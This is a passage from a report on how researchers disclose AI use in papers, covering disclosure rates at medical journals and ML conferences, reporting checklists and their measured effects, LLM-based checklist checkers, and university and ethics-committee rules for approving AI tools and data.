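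The better test of a disclosure rule is whether authors disclose more under it. About 70 per cent of journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers with disclosures came from those journals, which is roughly what we would expect if the policies had made no difference. This check is crude, since journals differ greatly in size and 76 papers is a small sample, but it gives little support to He and Bu's suggestion that policies may be moving some researchers towards declaring their AI use.

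### What happens when every author must answer

Most journals in He and Bu's study ask authors to add text if they used AI, a request that authors can overlook. Two groups of medical journals instead began asking every author whether they had used AI, the JAMA Network in August 2023 and BMJ Group in April 2024. Researchers at both groups published the results as letters in *JAMA* in early 2026.

Roy Perlis, an editor at the JAMA Network, and colleagues examined more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 of its journals up to October 2025. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3 per cent of them, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers*, and the rate rose from 1.71 per cent to 5.97 per cent over the study period. About two thirds of the disclosures concerned correcting or refining language, while 7.3 per cent concerned developing statistical models and 5.5 per cent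 drafting the manuscript. In an earlier conference abstract, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues describe the disclosure question as covering AI used to create a manuscript, edit it or help with either.

*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7 per cent. In 87 per cent of those, they said they had used it to improve their writing. AI-written code was mentioned in 15 manuscripts, which is surprisingly few for 25,000 pieces of empirical research.

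AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7 per cent disclosure rate with surveys in which 28 to 76 per cent of researchers said they used AI. They suspect under-reporting, as does Perlis. They are probably right, but the gap overstates it, because a researcher who used a chatbot once last year counts as a user in a survey, while journals ask about a single manuscript.

Machine-learning researchers disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements in 64 per cent of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40 per cent of those at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, although neither conference enforced its policy strictly. ICLR made the disclosure section compulsory for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read 160 of the resulting statements for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. Of these,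 159 reported help from AI, one reported AI only as part of the research method, and none reported that no AI was used.

| Papers | What authors had to do | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published papers, 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | Usually add text, if the journal had a rule | 0.1%, reaching 0.43% in early 2025 |
| More than 105,000 JAMA Network submissions, 2023–2025 | Answer a question | 3.3%, reaching 5.97% |
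| 25,114 BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | Answer a question | 5.7% |
| ICLR 2026 submissions | Add a statement, if they used an LLM | 64% |
| 160 ICLR 2027 submissions | Fill in a compulsory section | 159 of 160 |

BMJ Group's rate is about 13 times the highest quarterly rate He and Bu found. A compulsory question probably does prompt more authors to disclose, but this comparison overstates its effect. He and Bu counted published papers in every field and searched only two sections of each, while the medical journals counted submissions. At the JAMA Network, authors disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that the editors rejected or the authors withdrew before review than in those that editors accepted or sent back for revision, so counting submissions gives a higher rate than counting published papers would. Nobody has yet tested both formats with similar authors at the same journal, which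 would show how much a compulsory question increases disclosure.

ICLR's results may be due as much to its authors as to its form. Machine-learning researchers use AI tools heavily and have less reason to be embarrassed by them, and the 2027 statements came a year after the 2026 ones. ICLR also gives authors a list of research tasks with guidance on which to report. In 2027, 98 of the 159 statements went beyond language and reported help with code, research decisions or whole stages of the work.

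In a survey of just over 1,000 researchers, Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, found that 70 per cent of respondents in medicine said they always disclose their AI use, compared with 39 per cent overall. This makes the low disclosure rates in medicine more puzzling. Either most medical manuscripts involve no AI use that their authors consider reportable, or many respondents overstated how often they disclose it.

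### Why authors keep quiet

The survey that led Oxford University Press to rewrite its guidelines in September 2026 gives the best account of why authors don't fully disclose their AI use. Of the more than 2,600 researchers surveyed, 74 per cent were unclear about what to disclose and 44 per cent worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work. Only 36 per cent kept records of their AI use as they went. One respondent made their AI use undetectable, "as I'm not sure what to disclose". *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their use.

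The lack of records matters because people are bad at remembering how AI helped them. In an experiment by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, people generated ideas and wrote alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, many misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, and those who had mixed the two made the most mistakes. An honest author who fills in a disclosure form six months after the work may therefore get it wrong.

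Fear of being judged also has some basis. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 members of the US public judged a researcher who had delegated part of a project either to an LLM or to a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the LLM less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate work. They were not scientists, and they were not told whether anyone had checked the output. Experts can react differently. In a study that Leysen and colleagues cite, machine-learning experts rated three versions of an abstract, one written by people, one written by an LLM and one edited by an LLM. Those who knew which was which gave all three higher ratings than those who had to guess did, and they chose the edited version most often.

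Leysen and colleagues know of no study that isolates how an AI-use statement affects human reviewers' ratings of a paper. They tested the effect on AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun to use. They took 150 real ICLR 2027 submissions and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the AI-use statement. The statements ranged from declaring no AI use to declaring that AI wrote the entire paper. Six AI models then produced 23,652 reviews with ratings on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10.

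Statements that reported help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating. A statement that AI had done everything lowered every reviewer's rating, by 0.22 to 4.12 points depending on the model and the review format. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step, three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings. One of them, Gemini 4 Argon, lowered its rating by 0.48 points when it rated without writing a review first.

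To test how much a half-point drop in rating would affect acceptance, the researchers simulated a conference where one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4 per cent are accepted. They changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time. Because reviewers are inconsistent, they would reject some accepted papers on a second reading even with no change to the statement. Under the agent statement, the models with a significant penalty rejected a further 8 to 18 per cent of the accepted papers on the whole-number ratings that ICLR uses. Real conferences combine several reviews and a human decision, so the true effect would probably be smaller.

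An author who expects such a reviewer is safest describing an agent as an assistant, which is easy to do without lying outright. Leysen and colleagues found that most of the real statements said AI "assisted" the authors, a word that fits almost any share of the work. They suggest that venues consider withholding the statement from AI reviewers while still requiring authors to write one. This could also work with human reviewers, at least until they have rated the paper, though a reviewer who knows that AI wrote the analysis code might usefully check that code more closely.

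### A lie, a ritual or a habit

Researchers disagree about how serious non-disclosure is. He and Bu described authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would call non-disclosure a lie, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest.

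Whether Glynn is right depends on what the journal asked. An author who has a chatbot draft the discussion and then ticks "no AI used" has lied, but one who says nothing under a policy that exempts "light editing" may have interpreted the exemption more broadly than the editor does. Glynn wants publishers to drop exemptions with unclear boundaries, which fits his view. But that would produce many more statements about minor edits such as comma changes, and another group of critics thinks most statements are already worthless.

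*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) uses the term "paper compliance" for cases where authors satisfy a disclosure rule with a sentence nobody can check. It reviewed 80 recent articles from journals with disclosure policies. Fourteen disclosed AI use, but eight of those gave no detail of what the tool contributed. Only one left a trail that a reader could partly follow. The sample is small, and some of the other 66 articles may have been written without AI, so the review is better evidence of the quality of statements than of how many are missing.

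Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. In it, the authors declared that the LLM had played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that they took full responsibility. The statement may have been true in all 95 cases, but it is hard to believe that 95 teams reached that wording by thinking about their own work.

Mirończuk doubts that even a careful disclosure statement can do what editors hope. An author may truthfully report that a model suggested citations, but the reader still won't know whether the author read them or could defend the claims they support. Mirończuk thinks the author's ability to explain and justify each claim that AI helped shape is what matters, and that no form can establish it.

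Defenders of disclosure mostly have the modest aim of making researchers reflect, as many respondents told Weaver and colleagues. Perlis made a similar case for the JAMA Network's question, which he said makes authors "at least momentarily consider" that they are responsible for the whole article. Jackson and colleagues say there should be no penalty for using AI and that they just want to know how authors used it. Disclosure rates at the medical journals have risen, which may mean that authors are getting into the habit of disclosing, but AI use rose at the same time, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

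The habit argument is weaker for authors who don't intend to disclose their AI use. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist who reviewed for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference, handled 42 papers and judged at least 12 of them to be poor and heavily AI-written. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he calls the conference's disclosure rule so vague as to be "effectively useless". Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He still wants compulsory disclosure, but in much more detail. The BMJ Group researchers were more pessimistic in a preprint, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, writing that compulsory questions "may have only limited value" and that journals also need ways to detect undisclosed use.

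The two aims conflict in practice. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that researchers will comply as little as possible where compliance has drawbacks for them. If editors treat a disclosure statement as grounds for suspicion, they will get fewer and vaguer statements. A journal can reduce the conflict by promising not to count disclosed, permitted use against a paper and by reserving its penalties for false answers.

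### Forms that write the statement

Authors given a blank text box have to guess what to include in a disclosure statement. Several groups have built tools to help. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built and tested DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research), a web form that turns an author's answers into a statement. It lists six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. For each one, the author picks a level of AI support, from none to high, and can add a note on what the tool did. Other fields cover the tools and versions, the data the author gave them, any safeguards, the human checks and who takes responsibility.

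Before building it, the team examined 100 recent papers from selective journals and conferences and found two with AI statements, one of which said that the authors had used no AI. They also held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written such a statement. One of them, a professor of sports and health, said she would never think to declare language help. Later in the conversation, she remembered that she had used AI to come up with titles. Her case is a good argument for giving authors a list of tasks, which can remind them of uses they might forget if asked only to "describe any AI use".

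In the main test, 31 academics each chose a paper they had co-written and produced AI disclosure statements for it with and without DAISY. The DAISY statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Participants preferred the version they could edit after the form had generated it. They felt no less comfortable with the fuller statements, which surprised the researchers because authors worry about being judged.

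These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and the participants were volunteers writing practice statements. About a third worked in human-computer interaction, the designers' own field. Nobody checked the answers against what the participants had done, so a statement could be complete and still wrong. Authors may also interpret DAISY's levels differently and rate the same help with drafting as "medium" or "high". Because the form produces ready-made sentences, it could fill journals with the kind of identical text that Mohapatra and Pruthi found, unless authors add the notes. The trial did not test whether a form like this would persuade any of the majority of authors who don't disclose to start doing so.

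## Review checklists and whether they change reporting

Journals rarely check a disclosure statement against the work it describes. A review checklist can partly fix this. Authors answer a fixed list of questions about their paper, often giving the page that supports each answer, and a reviewer or editor can check that page. Medical journals have used checklists since the 1990s to improve how researchers report their methods, so the evidence on checklists is much better than the evidence on any AI rule.

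### Writing an item that a reviewer can test

A checklist item is testable if the reviewer has enough access and knowledge to check the author's answer against the paper. The item should cover one fact and specify where in the paper that fact must appear. The author answers yes, no or not applicable.

Checklist drafters often pack several facts into one item. The ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal experiments have 20 main items. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) had to split them into 108 questions to score papers. An author who has done only half of what a bundled item requires can't accurately answer yes or no.

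Even questions about a single fact vary widely in how consistently assessors answer them. Hair and colleagues had two trained assessors score every paper independently. The assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the animal species (a kappa of 0.90), but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test (−0.03). They evidently could not reliably recognise the unit of analysis. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), a study of another checklist, recommends that checklist developers test agreement on every item.

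"AI was used responsibly" is not something a reviewer can look up. An author who ticks it might mean that the paper discloses the AI use, that somebody checked the output, or that no patient records went into a commercial chatbot. "Outputs were validated" is a little better, but it would be true of an author who glanced at three outputs out of 2,000. Each can become a testable item, though a narrower one:

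| Vague item | Testable item | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| "AI was used responsibly" | The Methods section gives the name and version of every AI tool that produced or changed the data. Yes (page __) / No / Not applicable: no AI tool did so | Turns to the page and compares the tools named there with the analysis described |
| "Outputs were validated" | The Methods section gives the error rate that an author found by comparing a random sample of AI outputs with the source material. Yes (page __) / No / Not applicable: the results use no AI output | Looks for the number checked and the number wrong, and repeats a few comparisons if the data are public |

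Suppose a team had a language model sort 2,000 interview excerpts by topic. Under the second item, the team might report that one author checked 200 of them and found 14 errors (7 per cent). A reviewer can then decide whether that error rate is acceptable for the paper's conclusions. "No" is also a useful answer, because the reviewer learns that the team reports no such check.

Rewriting "responsibly" as checklist items leaves out part of what the word was meant to cover. If a researcher pasted patient records into a chatbot, the paper will not show it, so a reviewer can't check an item about confidentiality. An ethics committee is better placed to ask about that before the study starts.

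### Checklists that cover AI

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a 16-question checklist. They answer each question yes, no or N/A with a sentence or two of justification, and if they answer yes, they point to the relevant section of the paper. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist, but a "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. Accepted papers are published with their checklists.

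The last question requires authors to say whether the paper describes its use of LLMs if they are an "important, original, or non-standard component" of the core methods. Writing, editing and formatting are exempt. The exemption is clear, and so is where to check the answer, but "non-standard" is a matter of judgement. The N/A answer is also ambiguous because it covers both papers whose authors never used an LLM and papers whose authors used one throughout in a way they considered ordinary.

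Checking is optional for reviewers in practice. According to the template, reviewers will be asked to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but NeurIPS tells them in its handbook only to "feel free to use" it. Under the checklist's instructions, papers that leave it out face desk rejection, but no penalty is mentioned for a wrong answer. A false answer might still count as a breach of the conference's code of ethics, under which NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language-processing conferences, based its own author checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

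Medicine relies more on reporting guidelines, which list what each type of paper should contain. CONSORT covers randomised trials, and its extension CONSORT-AI, introduced in 2020, adds 11 items for trials in which AI is part of the treatment being tested, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. Two newer guidelines deal more directly with language models. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate LLMs for health care, and GAMER covers medical studies whose authors used generative AI as a tool. Authors fill in all of these lists, and only a journal that adopts the guideline can check the answers or reject a paper over them.

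Few journals had adopted AI-specific reporting checklists by mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) examined the July 2025 author instructions of the top 100 neurology journals. Ninety-six required authors to disclose AI use, but only one required guidelines for reporting studies that depend on AI (CONSORT-AI and its companion for trial protocols, SPIRIT-AI). Part of the gap is reasonable, since most neurology papers don't test an AI treatment, and TRIPOD-LLM and GAMER were new that year. The count also covers only one field.

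Other groups have written checklists that any journal could adopt. ISMPP's *Checklist for Authors Using AI in Research and Manuscript Writing*, from a society for medical publication professionals, asks authors to record the tool, its version and manufacturer, the dates of use and the parts of the paper affected. Those entries are easy to check, but a later item asking for enough detail for reproducibility is not. MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations* describes a checklist that an international panel published in March 2026 after auditing 15 publishers' policies. The checklist goes through a paper section by section, and authors can attach it as a supplementary file.

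Reviewers and editors can also fill in a form themselves. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) provides one for studies of how well LLMs choose which papers belong in a systematic review (a review that gathers all the research on a question). The reviewer ticks whether the paper reports each model's counts of right and wrong decisions, the share of relevant studies the model missed, and the prompts and code. Some items apply only to studies meant to guide real reviews, and others only to benchmarks. The person judging the paper does the checking, and the editor decides what happens if an item is missing.

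### A checklist that nobody checked

The best evidence on whether checklists work comes from animal research. In 2015, Hair and colleagues ran a randomised trial, known as IICARus, at *PLOS ONE*. They assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments either to the journal's usual process or to a group whose authors had to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page where they addressed each item. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. The journal accepted 340 manuscripts from the usual group and 332 from the checklist group, and assessors who did not know which group a paper came from scored them all.

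None of the 672 papers met every ARRIVE requirement. The median paper met 36.8 per cent of the relevant subitems in the usual group and 39.5 per cent in the checklist group. Only one of the 38 subitems improved significantly. It covered the animals' living conditions, such as temperature, food and hours of light, and the share of papers reporting them rose from 52.1 to 74.1 per cent. The checklist also increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

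The effect was probably small because *PLOS ONE* staff never compared completed checklists with the manuscripts, and they sent papers on to review even if authors ignored two requests for the form. This happened with 31 accepted papers. Authors also risked nothing by giving a page number for something that wasn't there. Such errors may be common. The Nature study cites work by Blanco and colleagues on clinical trials, in which the submitted CONSORT checklist matched the published paper in only one case out of six.

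Timing probably mattered too. On the day of submission, a laboratory can still add a sentence about what it fed its mice, but it is too late to randomise them. Authors could have written that they had not randomised, but nobody pressed them to do so.

The trial could easily have missed smaller effects of the checklist, because Hair and colleagues planned it to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30 to 50 per cent on a single subitem. In an exploratory analysis, 29.1 per cent of papers in the usual group and 41.5 per cent in the checklist group stated whether the animals had been randomly assigned. For sample size calculations, the shares were 3.5 and 7.6 per cent. The groups hardly differed in reporting of blinding, which means keeping the person who measures the results unaware of which animals had the treatment.

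### What editors added at the Nature journals

In May 2013, the Nature journals began requiring life-science authors to complete a checklist during revision and say where in the manuscript they had addressed each point. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* compared articles submitted before and after that date, and matched them with articles on similar topics from other publishers. It started with 448 Nature articles and 448 matched articles. Assessors read copies without dates or journal names and looked for four things that help readers judge bias: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis.

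Before the change, none of 203 animal studies in the Nature journals covered all four items. Afterwards, 31 of 189 did (16.4 per cent). At the other publishers, 1 of 164 did before and 1 of 189 after. The researchers had hoped for 80 per cent, which would require about 95 per cent on each item if the four are independent (0.95⁴ is about 0.81).

The separate items improved much more:

| Animal studies in Nature journals | Addressed it at all, before → after | Reported doing it, before → after |
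|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% → 68% | 2% → 11% (described the method) |
| Blinding | 6% → 63% | 4% → 23% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% → 64% | 2% → 15% |

Reports of excluded animals rose from 14 to 31 per cent. In the matched journals, none of the four changed significantly.

Hair and colleagues think the Nature journals did better because their editors were heavily involved, whereas the *PLOS ONE* trial involved only a request, with no follow-up. The Nature journals also made their request when authors had good reason to expect publication and an editor could hold the paper until they complied. Two other comparisons fit this account. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used software to score papers for rigour and found that *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points over a few years around the checklist's introduction. The score for the *Proceedings of the National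 Academy of Sciences*, which had published several reports calling for more rigour, rose from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. Hair and colleagues also cite a 2011 randomised trial in which checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final manuscripts.

None of this isolates the effect of editorial checking. The Nature study was not randomised, and its researchers say they can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the extra attention editors and reviewers were probably paying to reporting at the time. They never saw the completed checklists, so they don't know whether editors let incomplete ones through or disagreed with the assessors about completeness. The checking cannot have been very strict, since about a third of the later papers still did not mention randomisation. But the two studies together make it hard to believe that a form alone does much,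 and they give a journal good reason to pay someone to read it.

The NeurIPS checklist falls between the two models. Reviewers can see the answers, which the *PLOS ONE* trial did not provide for, but no particular person has to verify them. A question about LLM use in the methods is likely to get careful answers from authors who already planned to describe that use.

### Software that checks the answers

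Reading checklists is slow. Thirty-five assessors took 17 months to score and reconcile the articles in the Nature study, so several groups have tried to automate the work.

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested a GPT-4-based checker with authors preparing submissions to NeurIPS 2024. For each of the 15 questions on the checklist, the model received the paper, the author's answer and the justification, and returned a comment and a score. Only the authors saw the results. The checker rated all 234 submissions "needs improvement" on between 8 and 13 questions, and more than half of them on 12 or 13.

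About 70 per cent of the authors surveyed found the tool useful and planned changes. But of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. In one case the model mistook a thought experiment for a real one and requested details of the set-up. These complaints don't give an error rate, because Goldberg and colleagues did not have experts score the same answers. When authors resubmitted a paper without changing an answer or its justification, the model's verdict changed 19 per cent of the time, although some authors may have edited the paper in between.

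An assistant can be too strict without doing much harm, because authors can ignore bad advice. A conference that rejected papers based on the assistant's verdicts would have rejected every paper. Authors could also have fooled the assistant easily, since Goldberg and colleagues found that an author could raise the scores by having an AI tool rewrite the justifications, including with made-up content. A safer checker would look for the evidence in the paper and ignore the author's justification.

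LLMs can also be far too lenient. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) compared automated checks with human ratings on PRISMA, the reporting guideline for systematic reviews. On eight items, the automated check passed all 170 cases that the human raters had failed. In the largest group, 92 cases, authors had not described how they tabulated or displayed their results.

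Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 90 per cent of papers satisfy an item, a program that always answers "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time and never catches a fault. The same caution applies to CheckSupport, a more recent tool that picks the right checklist for a manuscript and fills it in with evidence from the text. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool chose the correct checklist 90 per cent of the time and was 88 per cent accurate on single items. It takes about 12.5 seconds per paper and runs on an ordinary computer, so an editor need not send an unpublished manuscript to an outside company. But *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) counts 37 points in the 2010 CONSORT checklist. At 88 per cent accuracy, a tool would get four or five wrong in an average trial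 report.

Simpler software does reasonably well on simple checklist items. In earlier tests by the Nature study team, programs that search for set patterns of words correctly sorted, for some measures against bias, more than 80 per cent of the papers that reported the measure and more than 80 per cent of those that did not. These error rates are acceptable for a tool that shows an editor where to look, provided a person decides whether anything is missing.

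### The box-ticking objection

Critics of checklists say authors learn to write whatever satisfies the form and go on working as before. The Nature results partly support this. Most papers that met the requirement on blinding or sample size did so by stating that the researchers had not taken the step. Of 182 animal studies after the change, 27 reported a sample size calculation and 90 reported only that there had been none. At NeurIPS, authors who resubmitted to the GPT-4 checker mostly rewrote their justifications, and more than half of the rewritten ones at least doubled in length. Only two of the 35 who described their planned changes said they would correct a wrong answer.

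The researchers on the Nature study reply that an admission is useful. A reader who learns that nobody was blinded can discount the result, while a reader of a paper that doesn't mention blinding has to guess. Similarly, a statement that "No author compared the model's classifications with the source" is embarrassing, but it helps readers decide whether to rely on the paper. Having to admit this may also prompt the authors to do the check, since they can compare 200 classifications with their sources at any time before publication, whereas they can't randomise mice after the experiment.

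This reply works only if a checklist item requires a specific fact. Authors can tick "outputs were validated" without thinking, and readers learn nothing from the tick. Reporting an error rate with a page number takes some work, and inventing one takes more nerve than ticking a box.

The length of a checklist also matters. Hair and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of important items, and the time needed for checking is another reason to do so. If an editor needs two minutes per item, ten items take 20 minutes a paper. For the 18,300 papers that *PLOS ONE* published in 2025, that comes to 6,100 hours, or the work of between three and four full-time staff. Checking all 108 of the ARRIVE questions would take more than 35 full-time staff.

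## University approval of tools, data and human studies

Disclosure rules and reporting checklists apply mostly at the end of a project, when authors write up their work. Universities also need rules for the beginning, because some mistakes can't be undone, such as pasting patient records into a public chatbot. They can enforce these rules because they buy the software and run the ethics committees that approve research on people.

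### Five steps before the first prompt

Combined, the published procedures of several universities have five steps. The researcher classifies the data, checks whether the university has approved the tool for that class, finds out what the supplier does with inputs, gets any approvals the project needs, and records the decision.

Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* use four data classes, from S1 (public) and S2 (internal) up to the more sensitive S3 and S4. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* puts health information, Social Security numbers and law enforcement records in one of its two protected classes, and student records such as grades in the other. Two people would put a spreadsheet of grades in the same class, but they might disagree about an interview transcript without names. Institute for Research Software's *GenAI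 and Data Governance for Researchers*, a UK guide from November 2026, settles one common dispute by treating data in which codes replace names as personal data. Classification matters for patents as well as privacy. Ohio State warns that describing a patentable invention to a public AI tool could count as publishing it, which would start a one-year deadline for a US patent application and forfeit most rights elsewhere.

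A tool is easiest to check against a list. Ohio State's technology office keeps a directory of approved AI tools that researchers and auditors can both consult. But a tool on the list isn't safe for every kind of data. Ohio State recommends approved tools for S1 and S2 data, though it says S3 or S4 data "can be included when necessary for education, business, or research". Almost any team could argue that its data are necessary, and the guidelines don't say who decides. San Diego State tells researchers to use only platforms it has licensed and to keep both of its protected classes of data out of them. Auditors would rarely disagree about whether someone had broken this rule, but it also stops health researchers from using a tool that is secure enough for medical records. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* avoids both problems by allowing identifiable or sensitive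 data only in tools that the university has approved for that class of data and that have a suitable data protection agreement.

A list of approved tools has to specify the type of account as well as the brand. San Diego State gives ChatGPT as an example of a licensed platform, but the licence doesn't cover a researcher's personal ChatGPT account. Models that run entirely on the university's own machines don't send data to an outside supplier. Ohio State generally allows them if security controls are in place and local IT staff confirm that the model has no web search or other feature that connects to outside systems.

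For any other tool, somebody has to read the supplier's terms. The Institute for Research Software warns that, with personal accounts, commercial services may use prompts for training by default, process data outside the UK or claim rights over what users enter. It advises researchers who want a new tool approved to consider where the data go, how long the supplier keeps them, and who owns the inputs and outputs. UC Irvine's *Artificial Intelligence + Human Research* (2024) tells researchers to treat AI as an outside supplier and leaves the contract to the procurement office, because "faculty do not have the ability to sign contracts on behalf of UC". The contract must include a data security appendix and, for health information, an agreement on how the supplier handles it, and an auditor can ask to see both.

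Who must approve a project depends on the risk. At Ohio State, a team that wants to send identifiable health information to an external commercial tool needs ethics committee approval, an IT risk assessment and a legal review "as applicable", so it is not entirely clear when all three are required. UC Irvine instead lists "red flags": identifiable information about students, employees, patients or research subjects; AI that makes decisions or recommendations affecting subjects; and AI translation of consent documents. It also tells researchers which office to contact for each type of data, such as the registrar for student records.

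Universities are most often weak on the last step, record-keeping. AACOM, an association of US osteopathic medical colleges, offers its members a template, *Policy on Faculty and Preceptor Use of Generative AI in Research*. Under it, researchers "must never" enter identifiable data about research subjects into unauthorised public tools, but they are only "strongly encouraged" to record which tools they used and what they entered. A college that adopts both rules has a firm ban but little evidence to enforce it. The record made at approval can be short, listing only the data class, the tool and account, the contract, the approver and the date.

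### What ethics committees ask

In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) apply the Common Rule, the federal regulations that protect people who take part in research. No federal regulations deal specifically with AI in IRB reviews, according to CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review*. The US health department's advisory committee on research participants (SACHRP) approved the recommendations in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. IRBs have since written their own questions about AI.

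Michigan added AI questions to its application form in May 2026. The first question separates studies that use no AI, or use it only for support such as drafting documents, from studies in which AI interacts with participants, analyses research data or produces output that informs the study. This is a better trigger than "significant use" because it depends on what the AI does in the study, so researchers don't have to estimate how much it mattered. A second question asks whether the tool comes from the university, an outside company or the research team itself. Michigan also lists what a study's protocol (its detailed plan) should cover when AI is involved.

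**Consent.** Michigan requires consent forms to describe the AI's role in plain language. Researchers should consider telling participants whether its output will influence decisions about them, whether their data will train the system, and whether they can withdraw their data after it enters the system. The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse (2025) offers sample wording for a study that sends survey responses to ChatGPT. It warns participants that their responses "can't be individually removed and may be used to train or improve the tool". Because this wording commits the researcher to facts about a particular tool, a committee can compare it with the supplier's terms. The committee can also notice if another paragraph of the form promises that participants may withdraw their data at any time. Rutgers University's *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026) is a consent guide meant to make committee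 review more consistent.

**Re-identification.** Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is, and research using only non-identifiable private information falls outside the regulations. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, writes that AI and large health datasets have raised new questions about how well this protects people. Lehigh University advises researchers to remove identifiers before using AI and asks them to explain how in their application. It adds that a tool may still infer personal information from patterns, and that file names, timestamps and location data can also identify people. A committee can check that a team has deleted names and cleaned file names, but it can't easily check what a model could infer from the remaining data, and a better model may infer more.

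**Monitoring.** Michigan asks how the team will monitor the AI's performance, including "model drift", in which a system's accuracy changes over time. Researchers must also get approval before they change how a study uses AI. This rule clearly applies when a team replaces one chatbot with another, but it is less clear whether it applies when the supplier updates the model during the study and the researchers have changed nothing.

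**Errors.** Michigan asks what procedures will be used to manage errors and who reviews the output. San Diego State requires applicants to describe how they will review or validate AI results. In both cases, the committee has to judge whether the plan is good enough. UC Irvine is more specific about consent forms translated by AI, which a human translator with specified qualifications must verify. It also wants to be able to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to defend the university and cover its losses if others make claims against it.

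European guidance is more general, and ethics committees may find it harder to apply. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are non-binding. The fourth version, released in October, states that researchers and their institutions remain accountable and that "Confidentiality is non-negotiable". In the May version, the Commission asked researchers not to give other people's personal data to external AI systems without consent and a clear purpose, but noted that data protection law may allow other grounds. It also advised research organisations to provide tools that they govern themselves, where possible.

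*Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026), an article in a newsletter for research compliance staff, points out that the May guidelines address researchers, research organisations and funders but not ethics committees. It makes a similar complaint about the European Data Protection Board's April draft on research data. Neither text explains how a committee should decide whether a particular study meets the requirements, and the article describes a serious shortage of AI knowledge on the committees.

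Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose matching the review to the maturity of the AI project and its potential effect on people. The newsletter describes a three-stage version of this approach. First, an AI system finds patterns in human data. Next, researchers test its output against real outcomes without letting it influence anyone's decisions. Finally, the system operates in a clinic or another real setting. Privacy is the main concern at the start, while harm from a wrong answer becomes an urgent concern in the last stage. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) also gives committees a structured way to review clinical studies, covering bias, systems that keep learning, identifiability and human oversight. A structured review helps committees ask the same questions of every study, but two committees could still accept different answers.

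### Thirty interviews and a chatbot

Suppose a sociologist at a British university has interviewed 30 nurses about staff shortages and wants a chatbot to summarise the transcripts. She has replaced the nurses' names with codes. Her consent form said that only the research team would read the transcripts.

She starts by classifying the data. The transcripts are still personal data because her code list links them to the nurses. Several nurses also talk about their own illnesses, and UK law gives health information extra protection as "special category" data. Deleting the code list would not necessarily make the transcripts anonymous, since a nurse who describes running the only children's ward in a small town is easy to identify.

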